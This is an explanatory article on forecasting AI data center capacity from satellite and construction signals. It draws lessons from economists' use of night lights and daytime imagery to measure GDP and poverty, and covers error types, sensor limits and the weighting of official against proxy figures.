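# Forecasting AI computing capacity from construction signals, and what satellite measurement of the economy teaches about it

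## Nowcasting, satellite images and AI data centers

Satellite nowcasting means using satellite images to estimate economic activity before official statistics appear. Economists have used lights at night to estimate national output, daytime photographs to map wealth, and pictures of oil tanks to estimate oil stocks. More recently, research groups and commercial firms have applied the same approach to AI data centers, the large computing sites where companies train and run AI models. They use land clearing, roofs, cooling units and permits to estimate how much computing power a site will hold and when it will switch on. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, announced a public database of these estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The database began with 13 US sites, and Epoch AI now covers 96 worldwide.

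Both kinds of work use a proxy, something observable such as a lamp or a fan, to estimate what outsiders cannot measure directly. A proxy's reliability depends on how closely it agrees with ground truth, meaning a trusted direct measurement. Economists have had decades to make that comparison and data center analysts only a few years, so most of the evidence on how such estimates go wrong comes from economics.

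### Why official figures come late

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a period, is a sum of many smaller measurements, some of which arrive late. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an "advance" estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second at 60 days and a third at 90. It revises the figures every fall, and more thoroughly about every five years. The most complete sources, such as tax records, can take months or years to reach the agency, but BEA argues that waiting for all of them would make the estimates much less useful (BEA, 2026). The advance estimate is missing the most data for the quarter's third month (BEA, 2015).

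The official GDP figures used as ground truth are revised and contain some estimation. From 2000 to 2024, the growth rate published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the advance and third estimates, and single quarters can change more. For the last quarter of 2025, BEA published growth of 1.4%, then 0.7%, then 0.5%. In *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), it attributed the final cut mainly to new data on wholesale inventories. That release was about two weeks late because a government shutdown in October and November 2025 had disrupted the schedule. The shutdown also kept the government from collecting consumer prices for October, so BEA used the average of September and November instead.

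Data centers enter GDP as investment, and estimates of investment can be revised a lot. BEA raised its estimate of growth for July to September 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) linked the change to consumer spending and to business investment, including the AI buildout. Much of the investment revision came from software, where BEA had corrected the price data, the news agency IANS reported in *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). BEA (2025) did not promise separate figures on business investment in data centers until September 2025. Those figures measure dollars, so nobody can use them to work out how many chips a given campus holds.

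### Nowcasts, forecasts and vintages

A nowcast is an estimate of the present or very recent past, made before the official figure is available. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs a well-known one for US growth, which its *GDPNow* (2026) page describes as a running estimate with no subjective adjustments. On November 25, 2026, the estimate for the quarter then under way was 2.9%. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) compares this with 4.3% for the previous quarter.

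A forecast estimates a future value or date. In November 2025, for example, Epoch AI forecast that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle equips for OpenAI, would pass one gigawatt of power in July 2026. Data center analysts also make nowcasts when they estimate a site's current capacity from a recent image. Both can be wrong because the analyst misreads the evidence, but a forecast can also be wrong because a builder runs out of transformers or changes the plan.

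To grade either one, an analyst needs the estimate as it stood on a given date, which statisticians call its vintage. Official figures have vintages too. On September 3, 2026, GDPNow gave 4.7% for the quarter that BEA first put at 3.4% and then at 4.3%. The same nowcast was therefore 1.3 points too high against BEA's October vintage and 0.4 points too high against its November one. A back-test, which checks an old vintage of predictions against what happened, has to specify the vintage of the official figure as well as that of the prediction. For data centers, this requires saving old copies of the database, since a live database overwrites its earlier estimates.

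### What the sensors can and cannot show

Most of the evidence comes from optical satellites, which record reflected sunlight and produce images much like aerial photographs. What an analyst can do with these images depends largely on pixel size. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels 10 m on a side, and Epoch AI expects one roughly every three days, weather permitting. At this resolution, cleared land, new roads and the outline of a large building are easy to see, so an analyst can date the start of work and the completion of a roof fairly closely. Cooling fans are too small to see, since even a big one, 5.5 m across, fills less than a quarter of a pixel.

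Commercial satellites reach resolutions of 30 to 50 cm, so the same fan spans 11 to 18 pixels and an analyst can count and measure fans. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, treats 50 cm as the minimum for identifying a data center's parts, and small fans need 30 cm or finer. Such images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and they come at irregular intervals. If a March image shows bare ground beside a hall and the next, from June, shows a row of chillers, the analyst knows only that the chillers arrived between the two dates.

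Cloud and smoke block optical images at any resolution, and no optical image shows the inside of a finished building. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that this limits the overall usefulness of satellite images for assessing data centers, because the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from images. FAS agrees that images don't show the chips, but holds that they still allow broad estimates of capacity and an independent check on construction. It adds that images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned.

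Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echo. Microwaves pass through cloud and don't need daylight, so radar can produce images regularly over rainy regions where optical images have gaps of weeks. Steel and hard edges return strong echoes, which makes new structures easy to detect. But radar images are grainy, and it is much harder to tell a chiller from a generator in them than in a good photograph. FAS lists radar as a subject for future research on data centers.

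Thermal sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, which helps show whether a finished building is running, something photographs leave unclear. SatVu's HotSat-2, a thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 m, which FAS expects to be enough to show heat from individual buildings. Drones can measure heat from closer range. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* describes a drone flight over an Oklahoma campus on July 15, 2026, which found a hall operating at least two weeks before the start date in an industry listing. In June, a thermal drone found no heat from two units in Vineland, New Jersey, although SynMax says many lists counted 100 MW there as operational. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an incentive to publish examples like these. Thermal measurements also can't identify which chips produce the heat.

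Night-light sensors measure the visible light that reaches orbit after dark, in pixels several hundred meters wide. They are suited to studying cities and countries but are nearly useless for measuring computing at a single site, because a data hall that draws 100 MW turns nearly all of that power into heat and may shine no brighter than a warehouse.

### An AI data center from above

Epoch AI treats a group of buildings as one AI data center if they run chips specialized for AI, share a hardware owner or operator, and stand near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb). The main buildings, or halls, are large and low, with flat, pale roofs and machinery around them. Warehouses look similar but have trucks and loading bays around them instead.

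Most of that machinery is there to remove heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that a modern rack of 72 AI chips, a little over two meters tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center. Liquid flowing through metal plates carries heat off the chips and passes it to water, which carries it outdoors. Operators commonly release the heat there with either cooling towers or air-cooled chillers. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller blows air over refrigerant coils and looks like a long box with many small fans on top; the units at Abilene have 24 each. Epoch AI uses a regression to estimate power from the number and size of these fans.

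Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in regular rows beside the halls and have no fans on top. A campus that makes its own electricity will also have gas turbines, recognizable by their round exhaust stacks. The substation, which takes power from the grid, is typically a gray lot full of steel frames and transformers, though in China and the Gulf it may be inside a building. It can also give a rough idea of the campus's size. At the Colossus site in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, FAS estimated a new substation's capacity at about 150 MW by comparing it with an older one of known capacity. The local utility's plans gave the same figure.

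This method doesn't work for some designs. The standard halls of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a single hall holds tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as racks draw more power.

### When a campus "opens"

Large campuses open building by building. In late 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would start operating in March 2026 and the whole campus by September 2027, a year and a half later. Epoch AI's March 24, 2026 entry for the Abilene campus listed two buildings as operational. Two more looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them, which suggested that they were still starting up. A sixth building had no chillers yet.

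An analyst has to choose which milestone to date. Epoch AI tracks the start of visible construction, the first operation on live power, and the point at which the campus reaches one gigawatt. For first operation, it assumes a lag of 150 days after the roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. Some companies call a site operational when it starts to draw power and others when the computers come online, so two sources can correctly give different months for the same building.

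### Power and computing capacity

Facility power is the maximum power that a whole data center can draw, including cooling. IT power is the part available to servers and networking. Facility power divided by IT power is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. The more familiar PUE is an average over time and is usually somewhat lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

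Computing capacity has its own unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e): the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's data sheet gives 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for one H100, a figure that assumes the chip can skip half of the work. Epoch AI halves it to 1.979 × 10¹⁵. For the two working buildings at Abilene the conversion runs:

- 206 MW of IT power × 1.4 = 288 MW of facility power
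- 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 254,674 H100e

The six digits come from the division and don't indicate precision. Epoch AI often does not know which chips a building holds and infers the type from what the owner has been buying, so a figure in H100e is usually more uncertain than the megawatt figure it is based on.

Which AI data center looks biggest can depend on the unit. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any known site, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW but more computing capacity, about 1.11 million H100e compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. Whether a site counts as a "gigawatt" campus can also depend on whether IT or facility power is counted. A site with 800 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.3 has 1,040 MW of facility power. These figures all measure capacity, and average consumption typically runs at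 60 to 80% of capacity.

### Four questions for every case

The economic cases and the data center cases use very different proxies, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

The first thing to check is coverage, meaning whether the dataset includes the site or activity at all. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales. The missing sites are unlikely to be a random sample. Epoch AI finds sites through news, company announcements and satellite searches, so it will tend to miss obscure ones and those under 100 MW.

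Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a range of about 71 to 140 MW.

Then the date, which has to refer to a stated event, for the reasons above.

The last question is stability, or whether the proxy keeps the same relationship to what it measures over time. Operators, for example, have often installed enough backup generators to carry a site's full load, so the total generator capacity in an air quality permit gave a fair estimate of facility power. Epoch AI now warns that backup capacity sometimes falls far below peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. An analyst who kept the old rule would underestimate power at new campuses with less backup, and checking the rule against old campuses would not reveal the problem.

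### Random error, bias and shrinkage

The kind of error in a size estimate matters more than the average error. In a hypothetical example, three sites have true capacities of 100, 200 and 300 MW, and three analysts each make a different kind of error in estimating them.

| True capacity (MW) | Random error | Systematic bias | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| 200 | 170 | 300 | 200 |
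| 300 | 310 | 450 | 250 |
| Total: 600 | 600 | 900 | 600 |

Random error makes some site estimates too high and others too low, so it partly cancels in a total, although seldom as neatly as here. If each estimate is off by about 20% and the errors are independent, the total for 25 sites of similar size will be off by only about 4%.

Bias pushes every estimate in the same direction, so adding more sites does not reduce it. At Fairwater, Epoch AI's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which was implausible for its size. At a smaller site, the same mistake might have produced a believable estimate, and it would have recurred wherever a builder used the same equipment.

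Shrinkage is the tendency of predictions to lie too close to the average. In the table every estimate sits halfway between the truth and the mean of 200 MW:

estimate = 200 + 0.5 × (truth − 200)

Models that learn from data pull their estimates toward the average whenever the proxy carries only part of the information, because guessing near the average keeps the typical error small. The total and the ranking come out right, but the smallest site is overestimated by half and the largest is underestimated by a sixth. The average error therefore understates the problem for anyone mainly interested in the largest campuses. An analyst who knows that the shrinkage factor is 0.5 can correct for it by doubling each estimate's distance from the mean, but this also doubles any random error in the estimates.

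## Night lights and national income

Economists have tested night lights more thoroughly than any other satellite measure of output. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) introduced most of the profession to the method, as a response to unreliable official growth figures in many poor countries. Johnson and colleagues had shown this unreliability in 2009 by comparing two editions of the Penn World Table, a standard international compilation of GDP data, released four years apart. Only five countries were among the ten slowest-growing African economies in both editions.

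The light data came from weather satellites of the US Air Force's Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), whose sensors were designed to detect moonlit clouds. Scientists at NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, discard nights with bright moonlight, late sunsets, auroras, fires or clouds. They average the rest, about 39 nights a year for a typical location, into a whole number from 0 (dark) to 63. Each number covers a grid cell of a little under one square kilometer at the equator. Henderson and colleagues used data from 1992 to 2008.

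Average brightness is a poor guide to how rich a country is, because it also depends on population density. Bangladesh averages 2.0 on the scale and Canada 0.9, although income per person is more than 30 times higher in Canada. The paper therefore compares each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in geography and in how people use light.

### The elasticity of GDP to lights

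The main regression covers 188 countries:

ln(GDP) = ψ × ln(lights per km²) + country effect + year effect + error

The coefficient ψ is an elasticity, the percentage change in GDP that goes with a 1% change in lights. The country effect absorbs permanent differences between countries, and the year effect absorbs whatever moves all countries together, including a switch to a more sensitive satellite. Henderson and colleagues estimated ψ at 0.277, with a standard error of 0.031, so when lights are 10% brighter than expected for a given country and year, GDP tends to be about 2.7% higher than expected.

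They also compared 1992–93 with 2005–06 to isolate long-run growth. The estimate was 0.320 for all 170 countries and 0.327 for the 113 low- and middle-income countries that they studied most closely. When they let each country have its own growth trend, so that the estimate reflected only fluctuations around that trend, it fell to 0.180 for all countries. Later researchers have mostly quoted the rounded figure of 0.3. Electricity consumption predicted GDP about as well as lights did, but electricity data were available for only 61% of the observations and seldom for regions within a country.

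The regression table reports an R² of 0.77, but much of that comes from the year effects rather than the lights, because most economies grew over the period. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, re-ran the regression with software that doesn't credit the year effects to the model, and the R² fell to 0.21. Henderson and colleagues report the same lower figure elsewhere in their paper, but it is easy to miss. For the long-run comparison, the R² is 0.28 to 0.30.

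### Combining lights with official growth

An R² of 0.3 is too low for night lights to replace GDP statistics, but lights can still improve those statistics. Henderson and colleagues worked out how much weight to give each source.

Let y be a country's true growth, z its official growth and x the growth of its recorded lights, each measured as a deviation from the average country. The model has two equations:

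z = y + official error

x = βy + light noise

Here β is the elasticity of lights with respect to true GDP, the opposite direction from ψ. Light noise includes sensor faults and real differences between economies. For example, a new steel mill gives off more light than a software firm with the same output. T is the variance of true growth, Z is the variance of the official error and X is the variance of the light noise. The derivation assumes that the official error and the light noise are unrelated.

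First, predict growth from lights alone. The prediction is ψx, and the regression slope is

ψ = βT / (β²T + X)

Next, find how far that prediction strays from the truth. The error is ψx − y, which equals (ψβ − 1)y + ψ × light noise. Taking its variance and substituting for ψ gives

P = TX / (β²T + X)

Now combine the sources, with weight λ on official growth and 1 − λ on the prediction from lights. Because the two errors are unrelated, their variances simply add, and the variance of the combined error is λ²Z + (1 − λ)²P. Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λZ = (1 − λ)P, and so

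λ = P / (Z + P)

Each source gets weight in proportion to the other's error variance.

The formula needs T, X, Z and β, and the data supply only three quantities: the variance of official growth, the variance of light growth and the covariance between them. Henderson and colleagues had to add an assumption. They took the World Bank's 0-to-10 score for statistical capacity and separated the 30 countries that scored 3 or less from the other 83. Then they assumed that 90% of the variance in official growth among those 83 was real. This yields T = 0.054, X = 0.128 and β = 1.15, with Z = 0.006 for the 83 countries and 0.037 for the 30. P comes to 0.0347, so the weight on official growth is

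- 0.0347 / (0.037 + 0.0347) = 0.48 in the 30 countries with weak statistics
- 0.0347 / (0.006 + 0.0347) = 0.85 in the other 83

The economy of Burundi, one of the 30, shrank by 0.71% a year between 1992–93 and 2005–06 according to official statistics, but the growth rate predicted from lights is 2.89%. Averaging the two in logarithms, with a weight of 0.484 on the official rate and 0.516 on the lights rate, gives growth of 1.13% a year. Over the 13 years, the official rate amounts to a 9% contraction and the average to a 16% expansion.

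Nearly all of Burundi's estimated growth of 2.89% a year comes from the constant in the long-run regression. The constant is 0.365, so the regression predicts about 2.8% growth a year for a country whose recorded lights did not change. The constant and slope imply that Burundi's recorded lights rose by only about 2% in 13 years. The estimate is therefore not satellite evidence of a boom, since it mostly reflects the fact that countries with flat lights usually grew anyway.

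Predictions from lights also shrink toward the average, as described in the previous section. With these variances, a country that truly grows three points faster than average will, on average, be predicted to grow only about one point faster. The noise that causes this shrinkage also explains why ψ is about 0.3 when β is just above 1. Without noise, ψ would be 1/β, or 0.87.

The weights depend heavily on the assumption about the better official data:

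| Share of variance in the better official data assumed real | Weight on official growth, 83 countries | Weight on official growth, 30 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.26 |

At 90%, the variances imply that the typical error in official growth figures for the 30 weak-data countries is about 1.5 percentage points a year, and that adding night-lights data cuts it to about 1.0. For the other 83, the error falls only from 0.60 to 0.55.

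Chen and Nordhaus (2011) came to a similar view in *Using Luminosity Data as a Proxy for Economic Statistics*, which applied a variant of the same method to countries and to grid squares one degree on a side. They put the margin of error in GDP at 10% for countries with grade A data and 30% for those with grade D, and found that lights add information mainly for countries with the lowest grades. Nordhaus told the US National Science Foundation that standard accounts for countries graded D and E are so poor "that lights may have value added here". Chen and Nordhaus gave lights less weight than Henderson and colleagues did. No one can settle that disagreement from GDP and lights alone, because the weight always depends on an outside judgment of how good the official figures are.

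The formula works for any two measurements of the same thing if their errors are unrelated. An analyst could use it to combine a data center's announced capacity with an estimate from satellite images. But if the analyst used the announcement to decide which chips were in the building, the satellite estimate would repeat part of the announcement's error, and the combined figure would look more certain than it is.

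### Saturation, blur and changing satellites

The DMSP sensor records any light brighter than 63, the top of its scale, as 63. Only about 0.1% of pixels worldwide reach this limit, but they are generally in rich, dense areas. In the Netherlands the share is 1.6%, and Henderson and colleagues had to leave out Singapore and Bahrain because so much of their territory was at the limit. A new office district in a city center already at 63 does not raise the reading.

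The opposite error occurs in poor, thinly populated places. Chen and Nordhaus later looked at 600 African grid cells with fewer than 10,000 people each. A newer sensor detected light in all of them, but DMSP recorded none in 72%.

Blur is a further problem. Gibson, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limits to Measuring Rural Economic Activity and Household Well-being from Space* that each DMSP reading takes in at least 25 square kilometers, and up to 60 toward the edges of the image. Many economists assumed that the sensor measured light at a scale of about one square kilometer because the files have cells of that size. One of the researchers traveled along the main road of Xiyang, a village in central China, photographing it every kilometer. Three kilometers out there were only crops and an unlit path, yet the DMSP value there was 67% of the value at the village crossroads, compared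 with 7% in data from two newer Chinese satellites.

Light also spills over borders. In one comparison of African cities with their hinterlands, Henderson and colleagues excluded Swaziland because most of its visible light was part of two extensions of the lit area around Johannesburg.

Saturation and blur make bright places look dimmer and their surroundings brighter. Regressing DMSP readings on those of the better sensor gives slopes of 0.4 to 0.7, whereas identical readings would give 1. This shrinkage is present before anyone fits a model to GDP, and it makes regions look more equal than they are. Machine-learned wealth maps show a similar pattern.

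Comparisons over time are also difficult because operators adjusted the sensor's amplification without recording the settings, and nobody calibrated one satellite against the next. The satellites also drifted in their orbits, so one that passed overhead at about 8 p.m. in 2012 was passing at about 5 p.m. by 2019. Year effects can remove only the changes that affect every country equally. From 1992 to 2008 the average DMSP reading rose 72% in South Korea and fell 7.4% in North Korea. The contrast is convincing, but the exact percentages combine changes on the ground with the effect of a change of satellite.

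Some of the light has little to do with general economic activity. In sub-Saharan Africa, areas where oil producers burn off natural gas make up 0.22% of the land and gave off 30.7% of the light in 2000. Most of that light came from Nigeria.

Since 2012, American satellites have carried a much better instrument, the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS). Each reading covers about 0.6 square kilometers, and the instrument can measure dim villages and bright city centers in the same image. *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (Gibson 2021) found that VIIRS had 80% more predictive power than DMSP for GDP across 269 European regions. *Which Night Lights Data Should we Use in Economics, and Where?* (Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson 2019) found that in Indonesia, DMSP was a bad proxy for GDP outside cities, and that even within cities its relationship with GDP was twice as noisy as that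 of VIIRS. The published version (2021) added China and South Africa and found that DMSP was a poor proxy outside cities there too.

The switch from DMSP to VIIRS, a better sensor, created a break in the record. The usual DMSP series ended in 2013 and measured light in the evening, while VIIRS passes over at about 1:30 a.m., when many businesses have closed. One group has extended DMSP past 2013 with readings from about 3:30 a.m. Others have degraded VIIRS images to resemble DMSP, which gives a series going back to 1992 but keeps DMSP's blur. Researchers who join the two records without allowing for the different hours may misread the resulting change in light as a change in the economy.

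### Farming areas

Night lights are a poor measure of farm output. Gibson and Boe-Gibson found that changes in a US county's lights were unrelated to changes in its farm output but were related to changes in the output of other sectors. Old sensors could be the reason, or farming may give off too little light for any satellite to measure.

In their 2025 study, Gibson and colleagues tested the two explanations in 1,460 rural Chinese counties, using DMSP, VIIRS and Luojia-01, a Chinese satellite that has a resolution of about 130 meters and passes overhead at 9:30 p.m. If sensors were the problem, Luojia-01 should have done best, but it did no better than DMSP at predicting county revenue, poverty or the output of farming and related activities. No simple regression of poverty on lights had an adjusted R² above 0.14.

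A repeat of the exercise in 265 townships, where fine resolution should help more, again found no improvement from one generation of sensors to the next. Population density did matter. Lights, together with satellite data on terrain and land cover, gave an average adjusted R² of 0.47 for the poverty rate in the more crowded half of the townships and 0.19 in the other half. Better sensors can fix blur and saturation, but they can't detect output that gives off no light.

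### Why levels fit better than changes

In China and the United States, places with twice the light tend to have about twice the GDP, but the relationship over time is much weaker. Across three studies of counties and states in the two countries, Gibson and colleagues report elasticities close to 1.0 when comparing places and usually below 0.1 when following the same places over the years. The R² is, on average, about 50 times as large in the comparison between places.

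An estimate of GDP from night lights can rank places very accurately and still be of little use for measuring year-to-year growth, partly for arithmetic reasons. Suppose that GDP differs between places with a standard deviation of 1 in logarithms, and that the estimate typically misses by 0.3, or about 35%. The estimate will then account for about 92% of the variance in GDP levels. Growth in a single year differs much less between places, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.03. Even if each place's error has a correlation of 0.99 from one year to the next, the change in the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √0.02, or about 0.042. That is larger than the variation in growth itself, and the R² for growth drops to one third. At a correlation of 0.9, it is below 5%.

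A light must also be strong to register from orbit. When researchers tried to make a dark stretch of wilderness visible to DMSP, they needed a bank of 1,000-watt lamps with reflectors, and the satellites still detected it on only half the nights. New suburbs with street lighting will show up, but restaurants that stay open an hour later won't, especially at 1:30 a.m.

Gibson and colleagues split the light from each of 3,109 US counties into the size of the lit area and the average brightness within it. The elasticity of GDP was 0.27 for lit area and 0.03 for brightness, which was indistinguishable from zero. Once an area has street lights it seldom goes dark again, so satellites detect decades of expansion much better than a one-year downturn.

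The size of the elasticity also depends on where researchers measure it and at what scale. These estimates from the same study follow places over time, using VIIRS data for 2012 to 2019:

| | Counties or districts: elasticity | R² | Provinces or states: elasticity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.184 | 0.067 | 0.660 | 0.285 |
| Indonesia | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.093 | 0.117 |
| United States | 0.176 | 0.047 | 0.066 | 0.023 |

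Grouping counties into provinces more than triples the elasticity in China. In the United States, where recorded light has been falling while GDP grows, grouping counties into states cuts it by more than half. So there is no single correction for scale. This weakens the common practice of using the 0.3 elasticity to convert a change in local lights into a change in local GDP. Henderson and colleagues did this when they concluded that total output in Africa's interior had grown 4.2% more than on the coast over 15 years. The direction of that result comes from the lights, but the 4.2% depends on a national elasticity holding for regions.

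Likewise, across data center campuses ranging from 20 to 1,000 MW, estimated and true capacity will correlate highly even if each estimate is rough. That correlation is weak evidence that an analyst can detect 10% growth at one campus since the spring. A count of newly installed chillers is a better test of growth, because an error in the assumed power per chiller affects the estimates for both dates in the same proportion and largely cancels in the growth rate.

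### Quarterly estimates

Daily satellite data on lights could help nowcast GDP, especially in countries that publish quarterly figures late or not at all. Henderson and colleagues were cautious about short-run use and said that lights were best suited to measuring long-term growth. In the crisis of 1997–98, Indonesia's GDP fell 13% but its lights dimmed by only 6%. They thought that lights might react slowly because they come from durable equipment. Their formal test found no difference in how GDP relates to increases and decreases in light. Gibson and colleagues, however, found that among US counties a fall in lights went with a larger change in GDP than an equal rise did, with elasticities of 0.22 for falls and 0.14 for rises. If the same is true of whole countries, a nowcast built on a single elasticity will understate recessions.

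The most developed quarterly work is *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, by Beyer, Hu and Yao (2022). They estimated the elasticity of lights with respect to GDP, like β above, at 1.55 for emerging and developing economies, with a range of 1.36 to 1.81 across groups of countries. At an elasticity of 1.55, a 2% fall in quarterly output would dim the lights by about 3%. Light data are noisier for some countries than for others, so assuming that countries share the same elasticity, comparing them shows how much of the variation in light is noise. They combined lights with official figures into an adjusted measure of quarterly activity. They also applied the elasticity to regions and found that richer and more densely populated ones suffered larger declines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

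This work continues. *Harmonized DMSP/OLS data*, a download page for country and district lights, cites a 2026 version of the paper titled *The Bright Side of Heteroskedasticity*. Heteroskedasticity means that the size of the noise differs between observations. The page's monthly VIIRS series runs from January 2013 to May 2024, which suits research on past quarters but is far from a running estimate like the Atlanta Fed's.

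Beyer and colleagues' elasticity of 1.55 means that lights change a lot, on average, when quarterly GDP changes. It does not measure how closely lights follow GDP in any one quarter, so it conflicts less directly with the weak county figures than it might seem. A country total also averages out much of the local noise that swamps a county. Partly for this reason, Chinese provinces have a much better fit than Chinese counties, although US states do not. Gibson and colleagues wrote in their 2025 paper that the literature consistently finds lights far better at explaining differences between places than changes over time, and they restricted their own test to differences between places. On this evidence, a quarterly estimate from lights is worth having for a country whose official figures are poor or missing, but for a single district it is mostly noise.

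A study of India shows how uncertain output estimates can be at that scale. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated that India's sudden withdrawal of high-value banknotes in 2016 cut district lights by 12 percentage points. They multiplied this by 0.3, which Henderson and colleagues had estimated from annual national data and the older sensor, to get an output loss of 3.6 points. The VIIRS elasticities for China would have given a loss of 2.2 points at the county level and 7.9 at the province level. Neither elasticity is right for India, but the gap between the two results gives a fair idea of how uncertain the 3.6 is.

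### Checking governments' figures

A government can alter its GDP statistics but has little influence over what a foreign weather satellite records. Myanmar's official growth was 10.0% a year from 1992–93 to 2005–06, while the growth predicted from its night lights was 3.3% a year. Henderson and colleagues noted that the regime "would not be averse to exaggerating GDP growth".

With the variances given earlier, official and light-based growth in the 30 weak-data countries should differ by about 2 points a year from ordinary errors alone. Myanmar's gap is about three times that. Burundi's is less than twice that, and in a group of 30 countries, one or two gaps that size would not be unusual. So night lights can be used to identify an extreme case, but they can't show whether dishonesty or an incompetent statistics office caused it.

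In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared many countries and found that the elasticity of reported GDP to night lights is larger in more authoritarian ones. Exaggerated growth figures would produce this pattern. If democracies reported growth honestly and autocracies multiplied it by 1.35, an elasticity of 0.30 in democracies would be about 0.41 in autocracies. Martinez concluded that autocracies overstate yearly growth by approximately 35%, so that true growth of 4% is reported as 5.4%.

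Martinez still found a gap between autocracies and democracies after controlling for a range of differences between them, including statistical capacity. These controls matter because autocracies may have different industries, be less urban or still be extending their electric grids, all of which affect lights. Income may matter too. Henderson and colleagues found a noticeably lower elasticity for high-income countries, many of them democracies, but their sample was too small to be sure.

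Another objection is that, by the formula for ψ, the slope depends on how much true growth varies as well as on how honest the statistics are. With the variances used for Burundi, if true growth had about 70% more variance in one group of countries than in another, the first group's slope would be about 35% larger even if both groups' statistics were perfectly honest. That figure is only an illustration, because those variances describe 13-year growth and Martinez studied yearly growth. But any test that compares slopes between groups has this weakness.

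The best evidence for exaggeration is the timing of the gap. An earlier draft from April 2018, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, found that the gap widens in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid, when it no longer gains by looking poor. A country's industries or electric grid are unlikely to change just before an election. Any explanation without manipulation would have to account for this timing too, so some exaggeration, on average, is more likely.

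The 35% is an average across autocracies, so it is a poor basis for correcting any one of them. China is an obvious candidate for correction. Its former premier Li Keqiang allegedly admitted that the country's GDP figures were unreliable, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. But dividing China's reported growth by 1.35 would assume that it exaggerates as much as the average autocracy. Night-lights data can't be used to check that assumption, because the estimated elasticity for China is 0.18 or 0.66 depending on whether the analyst uses counties or provinces.

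## Wealth maps learned from daytime images

Night lights vary little among places where most people live near or below the poverty line, because few of those places have much light. Daytime images show more, such as roofing material, roads and the distance to the nearest town. Direct measurements of poverty are scarce. According to World Bank data, 39 of 59 African countries carried out fewer than two surveys between 2000 and 2010 that could support a national poverty figure, including 14 that carried out none. Researchers have therefore used the existing surveys to train neural networks that estimate household wealth elsewhere from daytime images.

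### Training on night lights first

A convolutional neural network passes an image through layers of adjustable filters and ends with a list of numbers that summarizes it. Training adjusts the filters until those numbers predict something of interest. This usually takes a great many labeled examples, and a household survey typically covers only hundreds of locations. Xie, Jean and colleagues (2015), in *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping*, proposed a way around the shortage, which was to train the network on night lights first, since those are available for the whole globe. Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, tested the idea in Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Malawi and Rwanda. Their training had three steps:

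1. They started with a network that could already sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories, such as hamsters and weasels. Its filters could pick out edges and corners.
2. They retrained it to predict, from a daytime image, how bright the same place was at night. The filters came to respond to urban areas, roads, water and farmland, although nobody had told the network to look for them.
3. They used the network's summary of each image to predict survey results, with a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients so that it doesn't fit noise.

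The method uses night lights only to train the network to recognize which landscape features matter, not in the last step. Some of those features, such as roofs, also vary among villages that are equally dark.

The ground truth came from two sets of surveys. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) record what households own and what their homes are like, and researchers combine the answers into an index of asset wealth. The World Bank's Living Standards Measurement Study (LSMS) also records spending. Both surveys give locations only for clusters of households, roughly a village or an urban neighborhood. On clusters not used in training, predictions from the images explained 55 to 75% of the variation in asset wealth within each country and 37 to 55% of the variation in spending.

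The daytime-image method's advantage over night lights alone was smallest in the poorest clusters. It raised the R² for spending by an average of 0.12 in clusters below three times the poverty line, but by only 0.04 in those below the poverty line.

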